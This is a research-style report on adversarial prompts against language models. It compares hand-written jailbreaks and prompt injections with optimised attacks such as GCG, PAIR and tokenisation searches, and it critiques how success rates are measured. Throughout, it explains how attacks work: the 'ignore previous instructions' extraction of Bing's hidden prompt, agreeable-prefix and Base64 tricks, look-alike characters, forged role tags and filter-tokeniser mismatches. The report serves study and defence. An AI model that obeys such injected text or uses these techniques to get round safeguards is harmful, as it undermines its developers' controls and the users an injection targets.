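# Hand-written and automatically optimised adversarial prompts: interpretability, transfer and external knowledge

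## What adversarial prompts are and how they are compared

An adversarial prompt is a text that makes a language model behave in a way its developer or user does not want. For example, a chatbot may give out instructions that its developer trained it to withhold, or an email assistant may forward private messages because a stranger's email told it to. People write many of these prompts by hand, using role-play, invented authority, foreign languages or odd spellings. Algorithms produce others by repeatedly changing a text and keeping the changes that raise a score, and some of the results look like scraps of words and punctuation.

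Hand-written and automatically optimised prompts that break the same model can still differ a good deal in how understandable they are, how well they work on other inputs and models, and what the attacker had to know beforehand. These differences matter in practice because a filter that catches gibberish won't stop a prompt written as a coherent story, and an attack that works on ten models is a bigger problem than one that works on only one.

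### What a model does with a prompt

A large language model predicts text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary, often tens of thousands of entries long. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns each entry in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026), a good model given the words "The capital of Germany is" puts most of the probability on "Berlin". The system picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The model receives the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's question and any document the user attaches as one sequence of tokens.

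Neural networks calculate with numbers, so the model first replaces each token with an embedding, a long list of numbers that marks a point in a space of many dimensions. LMU's course notes *Introduction to Large Language Models* explain that training places tokens with similar meanings close together in this space.

Training works by reducing a quantity called the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the text it was shown. For a text of several tokens it is

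loss = − Σ log p(token | all the tokens before it)

If the model gave the correct next token a probability of one half, that token adds about 0.7 to the loss, and if it gave a probability of one in a hundred, the token adds about 4.6. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) uses the example of "The quick brown fox", where training raises the probability of "jumps" and then, once "jumps" has joined the text, the probability of "over". Training does this using the gradient, which gives, for each number in the calculation, how much the loss would rise or fall if that number changed slightly.

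A developer holds the text fixed and uses the gradient to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed, choose an output the model should not produce, and use the same mathematics to adjust the prompt until the loss on that output falls. But a prompt must be made of discrete tokens, and the gradient usually leads to a point in the continuous embedding space that matches no token. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) therefore could not directly apply the methods that worked on images, and had to search for real tokens close to that point.

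A model trained only to predict internet text will continue a dangerous request much as it continues any other text. Developers then train it further, commonly by having people rate its answers and raising the probability of the answers they prefer. For some requests, the preferred answer is a refusal. A refusal is still a sequence of predicted tokens that training has made likely after certain kinds of request, and the knowledge needed to comply generally remains in the weights. Many optimisation attacks therefore score a prompt by the probability that the reply will open with a word of agreement.

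### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and access

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injections by whose intentions the attack defeats. In a jailbreak, the user works against the model's developer, usually to get content that the model would refuse to give. In a prompt injection, a third party works against the user by placing instructions in text that the model has to process. The harm tends to fall on that user, such as stolen data, deleted files or unintended emails.

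Prompt injection is possible because applications join their own instructions to text from elsewhere. In 2022 the programmer Simon Willison discussed a translation service that simply added the user's text to the end of a fixed instruction. If the added text contains its own instruction, the model may follow that one instead. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve it for interview. Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers fixed by strictly separating commands from data, so that the database never runs data as a command. A language model just predicts the next token and has no such separation to enforce, and David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection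 completely.

Chat systems mark who is speaking by wrapping each party's text in special role tags. Experiments in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) suggest that this marking is weak. The study put identical passages of ordinary web text inside each of five role tags and built probes, simple detectors that work on a model's internal activations, to tell the tags apart. It then tested text whose style did not match its tag. Internally, the models represented text that sounded like a given speaker as if it came from that speaker, even when the tag indicated a different one.

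People use the terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" inconsistently. Willison (2024) complained that people kept writing "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, also allows for "direct" prompt injection, in which the user overrides an application's instructions. It reserves "indirect" for instructions placed in material the application reads, such as a CV. The techniques overlap too, since a line hidden in a web page can use the same tricks as a jailbreak that a user types.

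What an attacker can do depends on access. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels. With white-box access, the attacker has the weights, can observe the internal states and can compute gradients. The other two levels are both black-box, meaning the attacker can only send inputs and see what comes back. At one level, that includes the scores the model assigned to possible outputs. At the other, it is only the finished text, which is all that an ordinary chatbot user gets. Vassilev and colleagues use a wider scale, on which white-box attackers also know the training data and a range of "gray-box" cases lies between white-box and black-box. Few real attackers have white-box access to a commercial model, but researchers assume it when they test a defence, to see how the defence holds up in the worst case. Anyone can have white-box access to a model with downloadable weights, which makes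 such models convenient for developing prompts to use against closed ones.

Much of this vocabulary is older than chatbots. Vassilev and colleagues trace attacks of this kind to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to 2004, when researchers showed that altered inputs could fool the simple classifiers used in spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently used gradients to find inputs that machine-learning models misclassified, and in image classifiers the necessary changes could be too small for a person to notice. Researchers then turned to models that classify text or answer questions about it, where a changed word is always visible. By 2019 they had found universal adversarial triggers, short token sequences that work on many different inputs. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. Agents, which are programs that let a model browse, run code or send messages, later made attacks more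 serious because a hijacked agent takes actions. On images, algorithms that needed little computation beat anything a person could devise. Researchers brought those methods to language models hoping for similar results, but Nasr and colleagues found them slow, computationally demanding and often worse than a skilled person.

### From a person typing to gradient search

The simplest method is to type a prompt, read the reply and try again, or to copy a prompt that worked for somebody else. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) took its three human-written jailbreaks from a website where users voted for their favourites. Some people use tools, such as a translator or a program that encodes the request in another alphabet. Others use an attacking model, a second language model that drafts a prompt, receives the target's reply and a score for it, and revises the prompt. Genetic algorithms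 alter a pool of prompts and keep the best ones. Gradient search uses only the target's gradients and a measure of success, so no person or attacking model has to write the prompt.

Researchers classify these attacks in different ways. Vassilev and colleagues divide them into manual, optimisation-based and model-based attacks. Nasr and colleagues have four families (gradient, reinforcement learning, search and human) and treat them all as versions of one loop, in which the attacker tries something, scores it and uses the result for the next try. Chu and colleagues sort 17 attacks into six groups by how the prompt is produced. Their "feedback-based" group includes both GCG, a gradient search that needs white-box access and typically yields a meaningless suffix, and PAIR, in which an attacking model writes ordinary sentences using only the target's replies. This grouping is reasonable for their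 purpose, but using it to compare how readable prompts are would average meaningless suffixes with ordinary sentences.

This report classifies prompts by who or what changes the text. A prompt is hand-written if a person composed it, however many replies they read while doing so. Running the text through an encoder does not change this, because the encoder does not optimise anything. A prompt is automatically optimised if an algorithm repeatedly changed it to improve a score, even if a person wrote the first version. Some methods have versions in both categories. Crescendo, an attack that opens a conversation with harmless questions and gradually escalates, began as manual work, and its inventors later used another language model to automate all of it. The manual version counts as hand-written and the automated one as automatically optimised, but their transcripts might look much the same,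 so automatically optimised prompts are not necessarily unreadable.

### Interpretability, transfer and external knowledge

A prompt can be interpretable in two senses, and it can have one without the other. The first is whether a person can read the text. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, is a rough measure of this and is lower for fluent prose than for nonsense. The second is whether anyone can explain the text's effect on the model. A role-play jailbreak is readable, but its author's theory of why it works may be wrong, and a close paraphrase may fail for no known reason. Wallace and colleagues' algorithm found the trigger word "nobody" for a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Adding that word made the model answer "contradiction" for 99.43% of the pairs where the right answer was "entailment". Although no person designed the trigger,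 its effect has a good explanation, because the word matches a known bias in the model's training examples.

Transfer can mean that a prompt works on inputs other than those it was made for, or that it works on a different model. A prompt that works unchanged across many inputs is called universal. In transfer between models, the prompt is developed on the source model and used against the target model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe an attack method as taking a model, a set of requests and a judge of success, and returning changes to make to a request. Any of these three may differ between development and the final test. Changing the model tests transfer between models, and changing the requests tests transfer between inputs. Changing the judge also matters, because a prompt can be tuned to the quirks of the judge that scored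 it during development.

External knowledge is anything an attacker uses that does not come from the target model's own gradients or responses. A person might use a feel for persuasion, a rare language, a jailbreak found online or a description of the defence. Algorithms use external knowledge too. According to Chu and colleagues, all three of the attacks they tested that mutate or randomly search over prompts need human-written jailbreaks as starting points, while GCG and PAIR do not. PAIR still relies on external knowledge, because its attacking model was trained on a large amount of human writing. GCG comes closer to using none, at least when it runs directly on its target. If an attacker computes a suffix on a source model and uses it against a different target, the source model's gradients are external knowledge about that target.

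### What an attack success rate counts

Most of the evidence about adversarial prompts consists of attack success rates. An attack success rate is the share of attempts, prompts or scenarios in which the attack works, and it means very little unless the unit is stated. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name is misleading, because researchers usually report the share of goals achieved rather than the share of attacks that succeed. A goal is one forbidden request, and the attacker may have had many tries at it.

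Their main example is a published comparison on Llama 2 13B Chat, in which Generation Exploitation scored 89% and GCG 31%. For GCG, the experimenters took one reply per request. For Generation Exploitation, they took eight replies under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, used a scoring program to pick the most promising one, and counted the request as a success if that reply passed. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The gap between 89% and 31% may therefore be due more to the number of tries than to the quality of the method.

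Chouldechova and colleagues then put Chu and colleagues' 160 forbidden questions to Llama 2 7B Chat without a jailbreak, asking each one 50 times at a setting that makes the choice of tokens unusually random. For 83% of the questions, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on that model, but the judges were not identical, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. Even so, any method that reports its best result out of many should have to beat this baseline clearly, and several of the 17 scored far below it.

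Success rates are also hard to compare when they pool many people's attempts. Nasr and colleagues report that people broke 100% of a set of scenarios and a search algorithm broke 69%, but the human figure combines the results of over 500 participants in a competition. It means that at least one participant broke each scenario, and it doesn't measure how often one person's attempt succeeds.

Once the unit is settled, a comparison still needs a definition of success. This was easy in Wallace and colleagues' question-answering tests, where an attack succeeded if the model's answer exactly matched the planted phrase. With chat models, success may be harder to define because some of the test requests are not clearly harmful. Although two annotators checked each of the 160 questions, one is about how adult content creators manage their online presence, which doesn't violate any reasonable reading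 of a usage policy. Of the ten questions on political activity, Chouldechova and colleagues judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless.

The judge, nowadays often another language model, makes mistakes as well. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

(share of real successes the judge accepts) × α + (share of failures it wrongly accepts) × (1 − α)

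A judge's errors can make one model look safer than another when both are equally vulnerable, even if the judge is equally accurate on each. For example, suppose attacks truly succeed half the time on each of two models, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. If it accepts 90% of the real successes and 30% of the failures on the first model, the measured success rate is 60%. If it accepts 76% and 16% on the second, the measured rate is 46%. The same problem can affect comparisons between attack methods. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that nonsense suffixes are more likely to produce confused, invented replies, which common judges tend to accept as successes. That would inflate the measured success rate of gradient search relative to hand-written prompts.

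## How hand-written prompts exploit context and tokenisation

A person writing an adversarial prompt can choose both its words and their spelling. A model predicts its reply from everything in its context, so one well-placed sentence can change that reply. Spelling determines which tokens the model receives, and a change that a reader barely notices can produce a very different sequence. Context is easier to exploit because anyone can type a sentence and read the reply.

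### Why one sentence can redirect a model

Suppose a shop tells a model to summarise customer reviews, and one review ends by asking for a poem about cheese. The model reads the instruction and the review as one sequence. In ordinary writing, a later instruction often replaces an earlier one, such as when a colleague corrects a request, so a poem is a plausible continuation. Training can make the summary more likely, but the model could still write the poem.

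*ASIDE* (2025) explains that an ordinary model gives a word the same embedding whether it appears in instructions or data. The study's design rotates the embeddings of data, and models with this design separated instructions from data better, even without special safety training.

David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged program that someone without its privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable" and therefore advises developers to limit what a model can do.

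Exploiting a model's context takes no technical skill. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* describes how Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its hidden instructions by asking it to ignore previous instructions and say what was at the beginning of the document.

### Forty prompts with false labels

Branch, Cefalu and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to measure the effect in *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples*. Most of them worked for Preamble, the company that funded the research. They wrote 40 prompts that asked a model to classify an item and recorded its answers. They then added a sentence telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and give the item a false label very different in meaning from the right answer.

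Branch and colleagues tried this on GPT-3, OpenAI's large text generator, and on three smaller models, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. The smaller models learn by filling in a blank in a sentence using the words on both sides, so the researchers presented the classification as a blank to fill. People then compared the answers before and after the added sentence and marked whether the meaning had changed. The share of prompts with a changed answer, which the researchers call injection accuracy, was 0.425 for BERT (17 of 40 prompts) and 0.675 for both RoBERTa and ALBERT (27 of 40). For GPT-3 they show a single screenshot, in which the false label was almost 14 percentage points more likely than the correct one.

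Branch and colleagues also tested whether an automatic check would notice the corrupted answers by comparing the texts before and after, using standard measures of similarity. On whole sequences, the average edit distance, where 0 means identical and 1 means completely different, was only 0.014 for BERT, 0.026 for RoBERTa and 0.033 for ALBERT. BLEU-1, which measures how many single words two texts share, was between 0.986 and 0.997. The team concluded that corrupted outputs would pass quality checks based on such measures, and suggested that the failure might point to a larger, unexplained weakness in the design of the models.

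But the similarity scores hardly need explaining. If one word changes in a text of 20, the other 19 still match, which gives a single-word match of 0.95 however important the changed word was. The edit distance works out much the same. Counting each edit as 1, the formula is

distance = 2 × edits / (length of first text + length of second text + edits)

Replacing one word in 20 gives a distance of 2/41, or about 0.05. Changing "safe" to "unsafe" in a long report would give just as small a distance, and so would correcting a genuine mistake. Anyone checking a classifier would compare only the labels, and the average distances between labels were much larger, from 0.37 for BERT to 0.62 for ALBERT. BERT's median distance was 0 even for the labels, so at least half of its outputs did not change. By BERTScore, a similarity measure based on embeddings, BERT's outputs changed the most of the three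 models, although they changed the least by all four distance measures.

The injection accuracies are hard to interpret because the three smaller models were not trained to follow instructions. They predict a missing word from the words around it, and an added sentence containing the false label makes that label a more likely prediction whether or not the sentence gives an instruction. A fair test would also check whether answers change as often when the false label appears in a sentence that gives no instruction, but Branch and colleagues report no such control. Their annotators also counted any answer whose meaning had changed, so an answer that changed without following the injected instruction would count as a successful injection.

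Of the four models, GPT-3 was the most suitable for testing whether a model obeys an injected instruction, but the paper shows only one GPT-3 example and gives no success rate. (The paper's text mentions seven models, but its table lists these four.) The study is good evidence that people had noticed the weakness by 2022, but it doesn't establish how common or how serious it was.

### Better evidence, and a fading trick

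*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* tests the explanation more directly, using its probes to estimate which speaker a model internally associates with a piece of text. On one model, text written in the style of a user scored 99.7% as user text inside the user's tags, and still scored 87.6% inside the tags for tool output, such as a web page.

The study then tested 1,000 attempts to get an agent to send out private data. The success rate was 2% where the probes measured the least confusion about the speaker and 70% where they measured the most. This is only a correlation, but another experiment deliberately changed the style of injected text. The reworded text kept its argument but no longer sounded like the speaker it imitated, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

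Simple injections like those Branch and colleagues tried have largely stopped working. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, agents were asked to summarise a web page containing a hidden plain command, and on most models they followed it in 0–2% of attempts. The exception was gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model with downloadable weights, at 26%.

A model might resist because it represents the web page as outside material and ignores any command in it, or because it has learned from training that commands of this kind are usually attacks. Only recognising the source would protect it against wording it has not seen before. Skilled people still break models that score almost perfectly on standard tests, which is partly why the study concludes that current models rely mostly on learned patterns. David C similarly warns against filters that block known phrases, since an attack can be rephrased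 in endless ways.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Confusion about who is speaking helps to explain prompt injection, but it explains less about jailbreaks in which the user makes the request openly. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two explanations for jailbreaks, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Competing objectives arise because developers train one model to do several things, such as predicting text, following instructions and refusing some requests. For example, a library's chatbot might be trained to be helpful, to use whatever format readers ask for, and never to give away the ending of a novel. If a reader asks for a summary of a five-chapter novel in five sentences, one for each chapter, the chatbot cannot write a proper fifth sentence without giving away the ending. Its response depends on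 which part of its training had more influence, and a skilled prompt writer looks for requests where the training to refuse had less influence than the rest.

Mismatched generalisation arises because models learn from a much wider range of text than safety training covers. Suppose the developer used only English examples to teach the same chatbot to keep endings secret. If the chatbot had also learned Welsh from its original training text, a reader who asked in Welsh might get the ending. This would happen because the secrecy training did not extend to Welsh, not because the chatbot's aims conflicted.

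Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, all leading chat models in early 2023. They used 32 harmful requests from the developers' own safety testing and judged every reply by hand. To check for competing objectives, they compared some attacks with near-copies that lacked the feature thought to make them work. Asking GPT-4 to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase succeeded for 22% of the requests, compared with 6% when the phrase was a neutral greeting. Another attack, which set rules excluding the usual wording of a refusal, succeeded for 25% of the requests, and for none when the rules were reversed.

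These comparisons support the explanation, but the differences are only five and eight requests out of 32. On Claude, the agreeable phrase never worked, so comparing it with the greeting gives no information.

The main test of mismatched generalisation used Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-3.5 Turbo generally could not read it, and 91% of its replies to encoded requests were unclear. GPT-4 could read it, and the attack succeeded for 34% of the requests. GPT-4 was the more capable model, but it had a weakness that the smaller one lacked because it had learned to read Base64 without learning to refuse harmful requests written in it.

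However, the 34% success rate comes from a version in which the reply was also in Base64. When only the request was encoded, success fell to 9% on GPT-4 and to zero on Claude. If safety training had simply missed encoded requests, the two versions should have worked about equally well. Wei and colleagues infer that the part of the reply already written also influences whether the model refuses, and the agreeable phrase exploits the same effect. Their clearest example of mismatched generalisation therefore seems to involve some of the same mechanism as their example of competing objectives.

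Combining techniques worked far better than using one. The strongest combination succeeded for 94% of the 32 requests on GPT-4 and 81% on Claude. On 317 further requests, which the researchers had not seen while designing the attacks, it succeeded for 93% and 87%. For every one of the 32 requests, at least one of 28 attacks succeeded on each model, but this is weak evidence of how well any single prompt works.

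Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play prompt, including some that jailbroke GPT-4 most of the time, but other styles of prompt still worked on it. It also refused a harmless question asked in a role-play prompt, which suggests that Anthropic had trained it against role-play prompts specifically.

Wei and colleagues argued that larger models alone would not solve either problem. The method used for InstructGPT, on which OpenAI based GPT-4, penalised a model for moving too far from its original predictions, so the conflict with safety was part of the training objective. Each new ability, such as reading another encoding, also gives developers something else to safeguard. They recommended "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect.

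Developers have since made much progress by broadening the training. In OpenAI's published figures, which *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* uses as its baseline, standard jailbreaks succeed at most 4% of the time on six of the company's later models, including the GPT-5 family. This shows that developers can close many of the known gaps, but it doesn't refute the argument, because the same study broke those models with a new kind of prompt.

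### What later research has confirmed

Wei and colleagues acknowledged that they could confirm their explanations only indirectly, because the companies did not publish their models' weights or training data. Researchers have since looked for both effects in models they can examine.

A reward model is a separate model that scores replies during training. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compared reward models trained for helpfulness, for harmlessness and for both, and found a measurable tension between the two aims when one model had to learn both. However, the models trained only for harmlessness did better than those trained only for helpfulness on some helpfulness tests, particularly tests designed to catch replies that are superficially helpful but imprecise, so the two aims are not simple opposites. These results support the idea that training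 contains a conflict, but they don't show that any particular jailbreak succeeds because of it.

Studies of the chat models themselves provide more direct evidence of competing objectives. *SpecCloak* (2026) cites work by Deng and others on attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information between tokens, which found that some heads favour continuing the text, others are connected with safety, and the two compete. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) cites evidence that certain jailbreaks weaken the refusal even though the model still internally represents the request as harmful. This roughly fits the competing-objectives explanation, since the model has identified the request correctly but something else outweighs the refusal.

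*HARC* (2026) measured two internal signals, one for harmfulness and one for refusal, in a model as it processed three kinds of attack. DAN, a well-known role-play prompt, lowered the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal intact. CodeAttack, which presents the request as programming code, lowered both, so the signals were much like those for a harmless prompt. This fits mismatched generalisation. PAIR, in which an attacking model rewrites the request, lowered the harmfulness signal but raised the refusal signal, which neither explanation accounts for very well. For DAN and PAIR, both signals became strong again after the model had started replying, when it was already committed to an answer.

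*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls competing objectives and mismatched generalisation a hypothesis, and adds a third weakness, a general lack of robustness. The caution seems justified because, although both explanations describe real patterns, someone could fit almost any successful jailbreak to either of them afterwards. Measurements like those in *HARC* are more informative because they could show that a prompt fits neither.

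### How spelling changes the tokens

Most tokenisers use byte-pair encoding. It starts with single characters or bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a sample of text, and adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new piece. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the planned size. If "t" and "h" are the most common neighbours, "th" becomes a piece, and "the" may follow later. The tokeniser then applies the same merges in the same order to any new text, so the same string always produces the same tokens.

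A tokeniser encodes common words as one or two tokens but breaks unusual strings into fragments. A reader recognises "pengiun" as a slip for "penguin", but the tokeniser treats them as different strings. Look-alike characters are even harder for a reader to notice. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" usually look identical on screen, but computers store them as different characters. An encoding such as Base64 replaces the whole text, but a person with a converter can still recover the message exactly. *Broken-Token* (2025) found that tokenisers typically split disguised text into far more, shorter tokens than normal text, and proposed counting characters per token to detect it.

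People used these tricks on automatic moderation before modern chatbots existed. *All You Need is "Love"* (2018) examined how removing the spaces between words affects hate-speech detectors. A detector that works word by word then receives the whole comment as one unfamiliar word, while one that works character by character loses only the spaces. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) describes a subtler version, in which look-alike or invisible characters turn important words into an "unknown" token or into the wrong pieces. An algorithm chose where to put the characters, so the attack was automatically optimised, although a person could use the same trick by hand.

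Misspellings can also make a model less accurate, and correcting them may not restore its accuracy. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) introduced typos into maths problems and yes-or-no questions for four models. A correction program restored 67% of the damaged words, but accuracy did not recover significantly in any of the eight combinations of model and task, and it fell significantly in one. Each combination used only 100 questions, so the experiment might have missed a small recovery. It measured wrong answers, not jailbreaks, but it suggests that spelling correction would be a weak defence.

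### Different splits of the same text

The same string can usually be split into tokens from a model's vocabulary in many ways. Llama 3's tokeniser divides "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", although its vocabulary also contains "peng" and "uin". The number of possible splits grows exponentially with the length of the text, but the tokeniser uses only one of them.

Models can read text surprisingly well when it is split into tokens in unusual ways. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested this on 20 benchmarks. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4% of its normal performance with random splits and 90.8% with text split letter by letter. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept 87.7% and 79.4%, and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct kept 73.1% and 62.0%. In some tasks, a different split improved performance. Grouping the digits of long numbers in threes from the right, as people do when they write thousands,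 raised Llama's accuracy at adding and subtracting them from 36.5% to 70.2%.

Zheng and colleagues think that the models mistake unusually tokenised text for misspelt text. Models trained only to predict text partly understood the unusually tokenised text, but tended to imitate the supposed mistakes and produced nonsense. Models gave normal answers once developers trained them to follow instructions, apparently because that training separates the user's message from the reply. A model can then answer a badly spelt question without copying the spelling.

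If a model understands a request split into tokens in a way that its safety training never used, it might answer when it would otherwise refuse. Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) tested this in *Adversarial Tokenization* on Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, leaving every character of the request unchanged. They first tried random splits of one harmful request. Splits further from the normal one generally got more compliant answers, although on Llama 3 the effect weakened at the greatest distances, probably because the model understood the request less well.

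They then wrote a search algorithm that repeatedly makes small changes to the split and keeps the version most likely to make the model begin its reply by agreeing. An automatic judge scored the replies from 0 to 1 for how fully they answered a standard set of harmful requests. The table compares the search with GCG, the gradient search that adds a suffix; AutoDAN, which uses a genetic algorithm; and FFA, which uses fixed templates written to deceive the model.

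| Average score (0 to 1) | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal split | 0.023 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| Search over splits | 0.275 | 0.150 | 0.214 |
| GCG | 0.073 | 0.170 | 0.044 |
| AutoDAN | 0.060 | 0.429 | 0.239 |
| FFA | 0.022 | 0.109 | 0.447 |

Changing the split helped on all three models, but it beat the other methods only on Llama 3. The results are average scores, not attack success rates, so they can't be compared directly with the percentages Wei and colleagues report.

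The experiment is nevertheless one of the cleaner tests of mismatched generalisation, because the request contains no new instruction, role or phrase that could compete with the refusal. Geh and colleagues suggest, much as Wei and colleagues would, that training on huge amounts of text spreads a word's meaning across many possible splits, while safety training uses much less text and only the normal split. This explanation is plausible, but the search looks for splits that favour agreement, so the table doesn't show how well safety training covers unusual splits in general. The random splits test this more directly, but for only one request. *The Tokens Remember* (2026) also uses alternative splits, in this case to recover information that developers had tried to edit out of a model.

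### Tokens that a model barely learned

A vocabulary can also contain tokens that rarely occur in a model's training text. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, call these under-trained tokens. Developers usually build the tokeniser separately, from a smaller collection of text. A strange string that appears often enough in that collection gets its own token, but if the string is missing from the model's training text, the model never learns how to use the token.

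GPT-2's vocabulary includes tokens that are parts of usernames, and "SolidGoldMagikarp", which gave the paper its title. In StarCoder2, a code-generation model, several such tokens came from a single document about very long variable names.

These tokens can be found from the model's weights. A common training setting shrinks all embeddings slightly at every step, and only tokens that appear in the text receive updates to counteract this. The embedding of a token that never appears therefore drifts towards zero or stays near its small starting value. Some models use the same embeddings for reading and producing tokens, and for those Land and Bartolo used another method. They averaged the embeddings of tokens known to be unused, called the result u, and compared every other embedding E with it:

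distance = 1 − (E · u) / (‖E‖ × ‖u‖)

A distance near zero means a token's embedding points in almost the same direction as the embeddings of the unused tokens. The researchers took the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary, prompted the model to repeat each token, and counted the tokens it still gave a probability below 1%.

Every model tested had some under-trained tokens, typically between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. Besides vocabulary size, the number depended mainly on whether the tokeniser and the model were trained on similar text. GPT-J reused GPT-2's tokeniser with different training data and had 200 confirmed under-trained tokens, compared with 67 for the largest GPT-2 model. GPT-NeoX, whose tokeniser was trained on the same data as the model, had only 10.

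Land and Bartolo also tried likely strings on closed models. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled many of them, producing different text or repeating themselves. Some strings caused problems for Claude 2.1, but none did for the Claude 3 models, which appear to use a different tokeniser.

An under-trained token can disrupt an application, and Land and Bartolo note that attackers might also use one to get around safeguards. Their experiments measured whether a model could repeat a string, not whether the string got around safeguards. A model that responds to a strange token with gibberish has malfunctioned without giving the attacker anything useful.

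### When a filter and a model read different tokens

Many applications use a smaller model to filter out dangerous prompts before they reach the main model, and the two may use different tokenisers. An altered word can then split into pieces that are meaningless to the filter, while the main model still interprets the word correctly. In *TokenBreak* (2025), filters using WordPiece, the type of tokeniser found in BERT, failed most often, those using byte-pair encoding failed less often, and those using Unigram did not fail. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of image generators, found that look-alike letters got words past a filter mainly when the filter's tokeniser replaced the altered word with an "unknown" token.

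Giving the filter and the model the same tokeniser does not fully solve the problem. Llama Guard, a filter that shares Llama 3's tokeniser, normally missed about 3% of the harmful requests that Geh and colleagues tested. It missed 16% when they used the splits found by their search, even though the search had targeted Llama 3 and not the filter. The failure rate of ShieldGemma, which shares Gemma 2's tokeniser, rose from 53% to 63%, but this filter was already unreliable without the attack. A filter can also fail because it is less capable than the model it protects. Wei and colleagues point out that a filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot recognise a harmful request written in it.

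Tokenisation can also let users forge the role tags that mark who is speaking. Each tag is a reserved token with a written form, and some tokenisers convert that written form into the reserved token when a user types it. *Nameless Tokenization* (2026) tested 16,415 altered versions of these written forms and found that 27.3% still produced a reserved token without a defence. An existing setting reduced this to 5.1% overall, but only to 18.3% on Qwen3.8-27B. The study's own change to the tokeniser reduced it to zero. That change should stop users from forging the tags, but it would not help with text that merely sounds like another speaker.

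### What a person can find unaided

Prompt writers need the least help when they redirect a model through context. They can read the reply, guess what went wrong and try different wording, or build up to a request over several turns. The resulting prompts are usually fluent enough to pass a filter that catches gibberish.

People can also try misspellings, missing spaces, look-alike letters and encodings, with the help of a character table or free converter. They often know such tricks already from evading spam and moderation filters, or they can ask a model for one. When Wei and colleagues asked models to disguise requests in a form they could still read, Claude produced Base64 and GPT-4 produced Spanish with numbers and symbols replacing some letters. These disguises work only if the target model can understand them. GPT-4 was poor at reading ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13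 places, and 62% of its replies to ROT13 requests were unclear.

Under-trained tokens are harder to find by hand. Someone might come across one by pasting in an odd username, but a systematic search requires the model's vocabulary and preferably its weights. With a published list of candidates, a person only has to ask the model to repeat each string.

Someone who can only type text cannot use alternative splits, because the tokeniser turns the text into its normal tokens. SpecterOps' *Tokenization Confusion* (2025) notes that security testers usually work through web forms or programming interfaces and cannot submit individual tokens. The search by Geh and colleagues also needs the probabilities that the model assigns to possible replies, which many companies do not provide. Under the definition used here, the search produces automatically optimised prompts, even though their text looks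 exactly like something a person typed.

A person who finds a misspelling that works may not know why it does. It may have escaped a list of banned words, become an unknown token in a filter, or reached the model in a form that its safety training did not cover. All three would look the same in a chat window, and telling them apart requires access to the filter, the tokeniser or the model's internal signals.

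## How gradient search finds adversarial triggers

Gradient search uses the model's weights to estimate how much closer each token in the vocabulary would bring the model to an output the attacker has chosen. This requires white-box access, but the attacker doesn't have to guess which words will work, as someone writing a prompt by hand does, or have a theory about why they should.

### Why text is harder to optimise than images

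A digital image is a grid of numbers, each of which can change slightly. If the gradient indicates that a brighter pixel would lower the loss, the attacker brightens it a little, recalculates the gradient and repeats. Because the steps are small, the gradient predicts their effect on the loss well. An attacker can't change text in such small steps, because any change replaces one token with another, whose embedding may be far from the old one's.

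Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, also point out that limiting how far the pixels may change keeps an altered image looking much like the original. No such simple limit works for text, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. When they wrote, attacks on image classifiers regularly reduced accuracy to zero, while a leading attack on BERT left it classifying 10.6% of news stories correctly.

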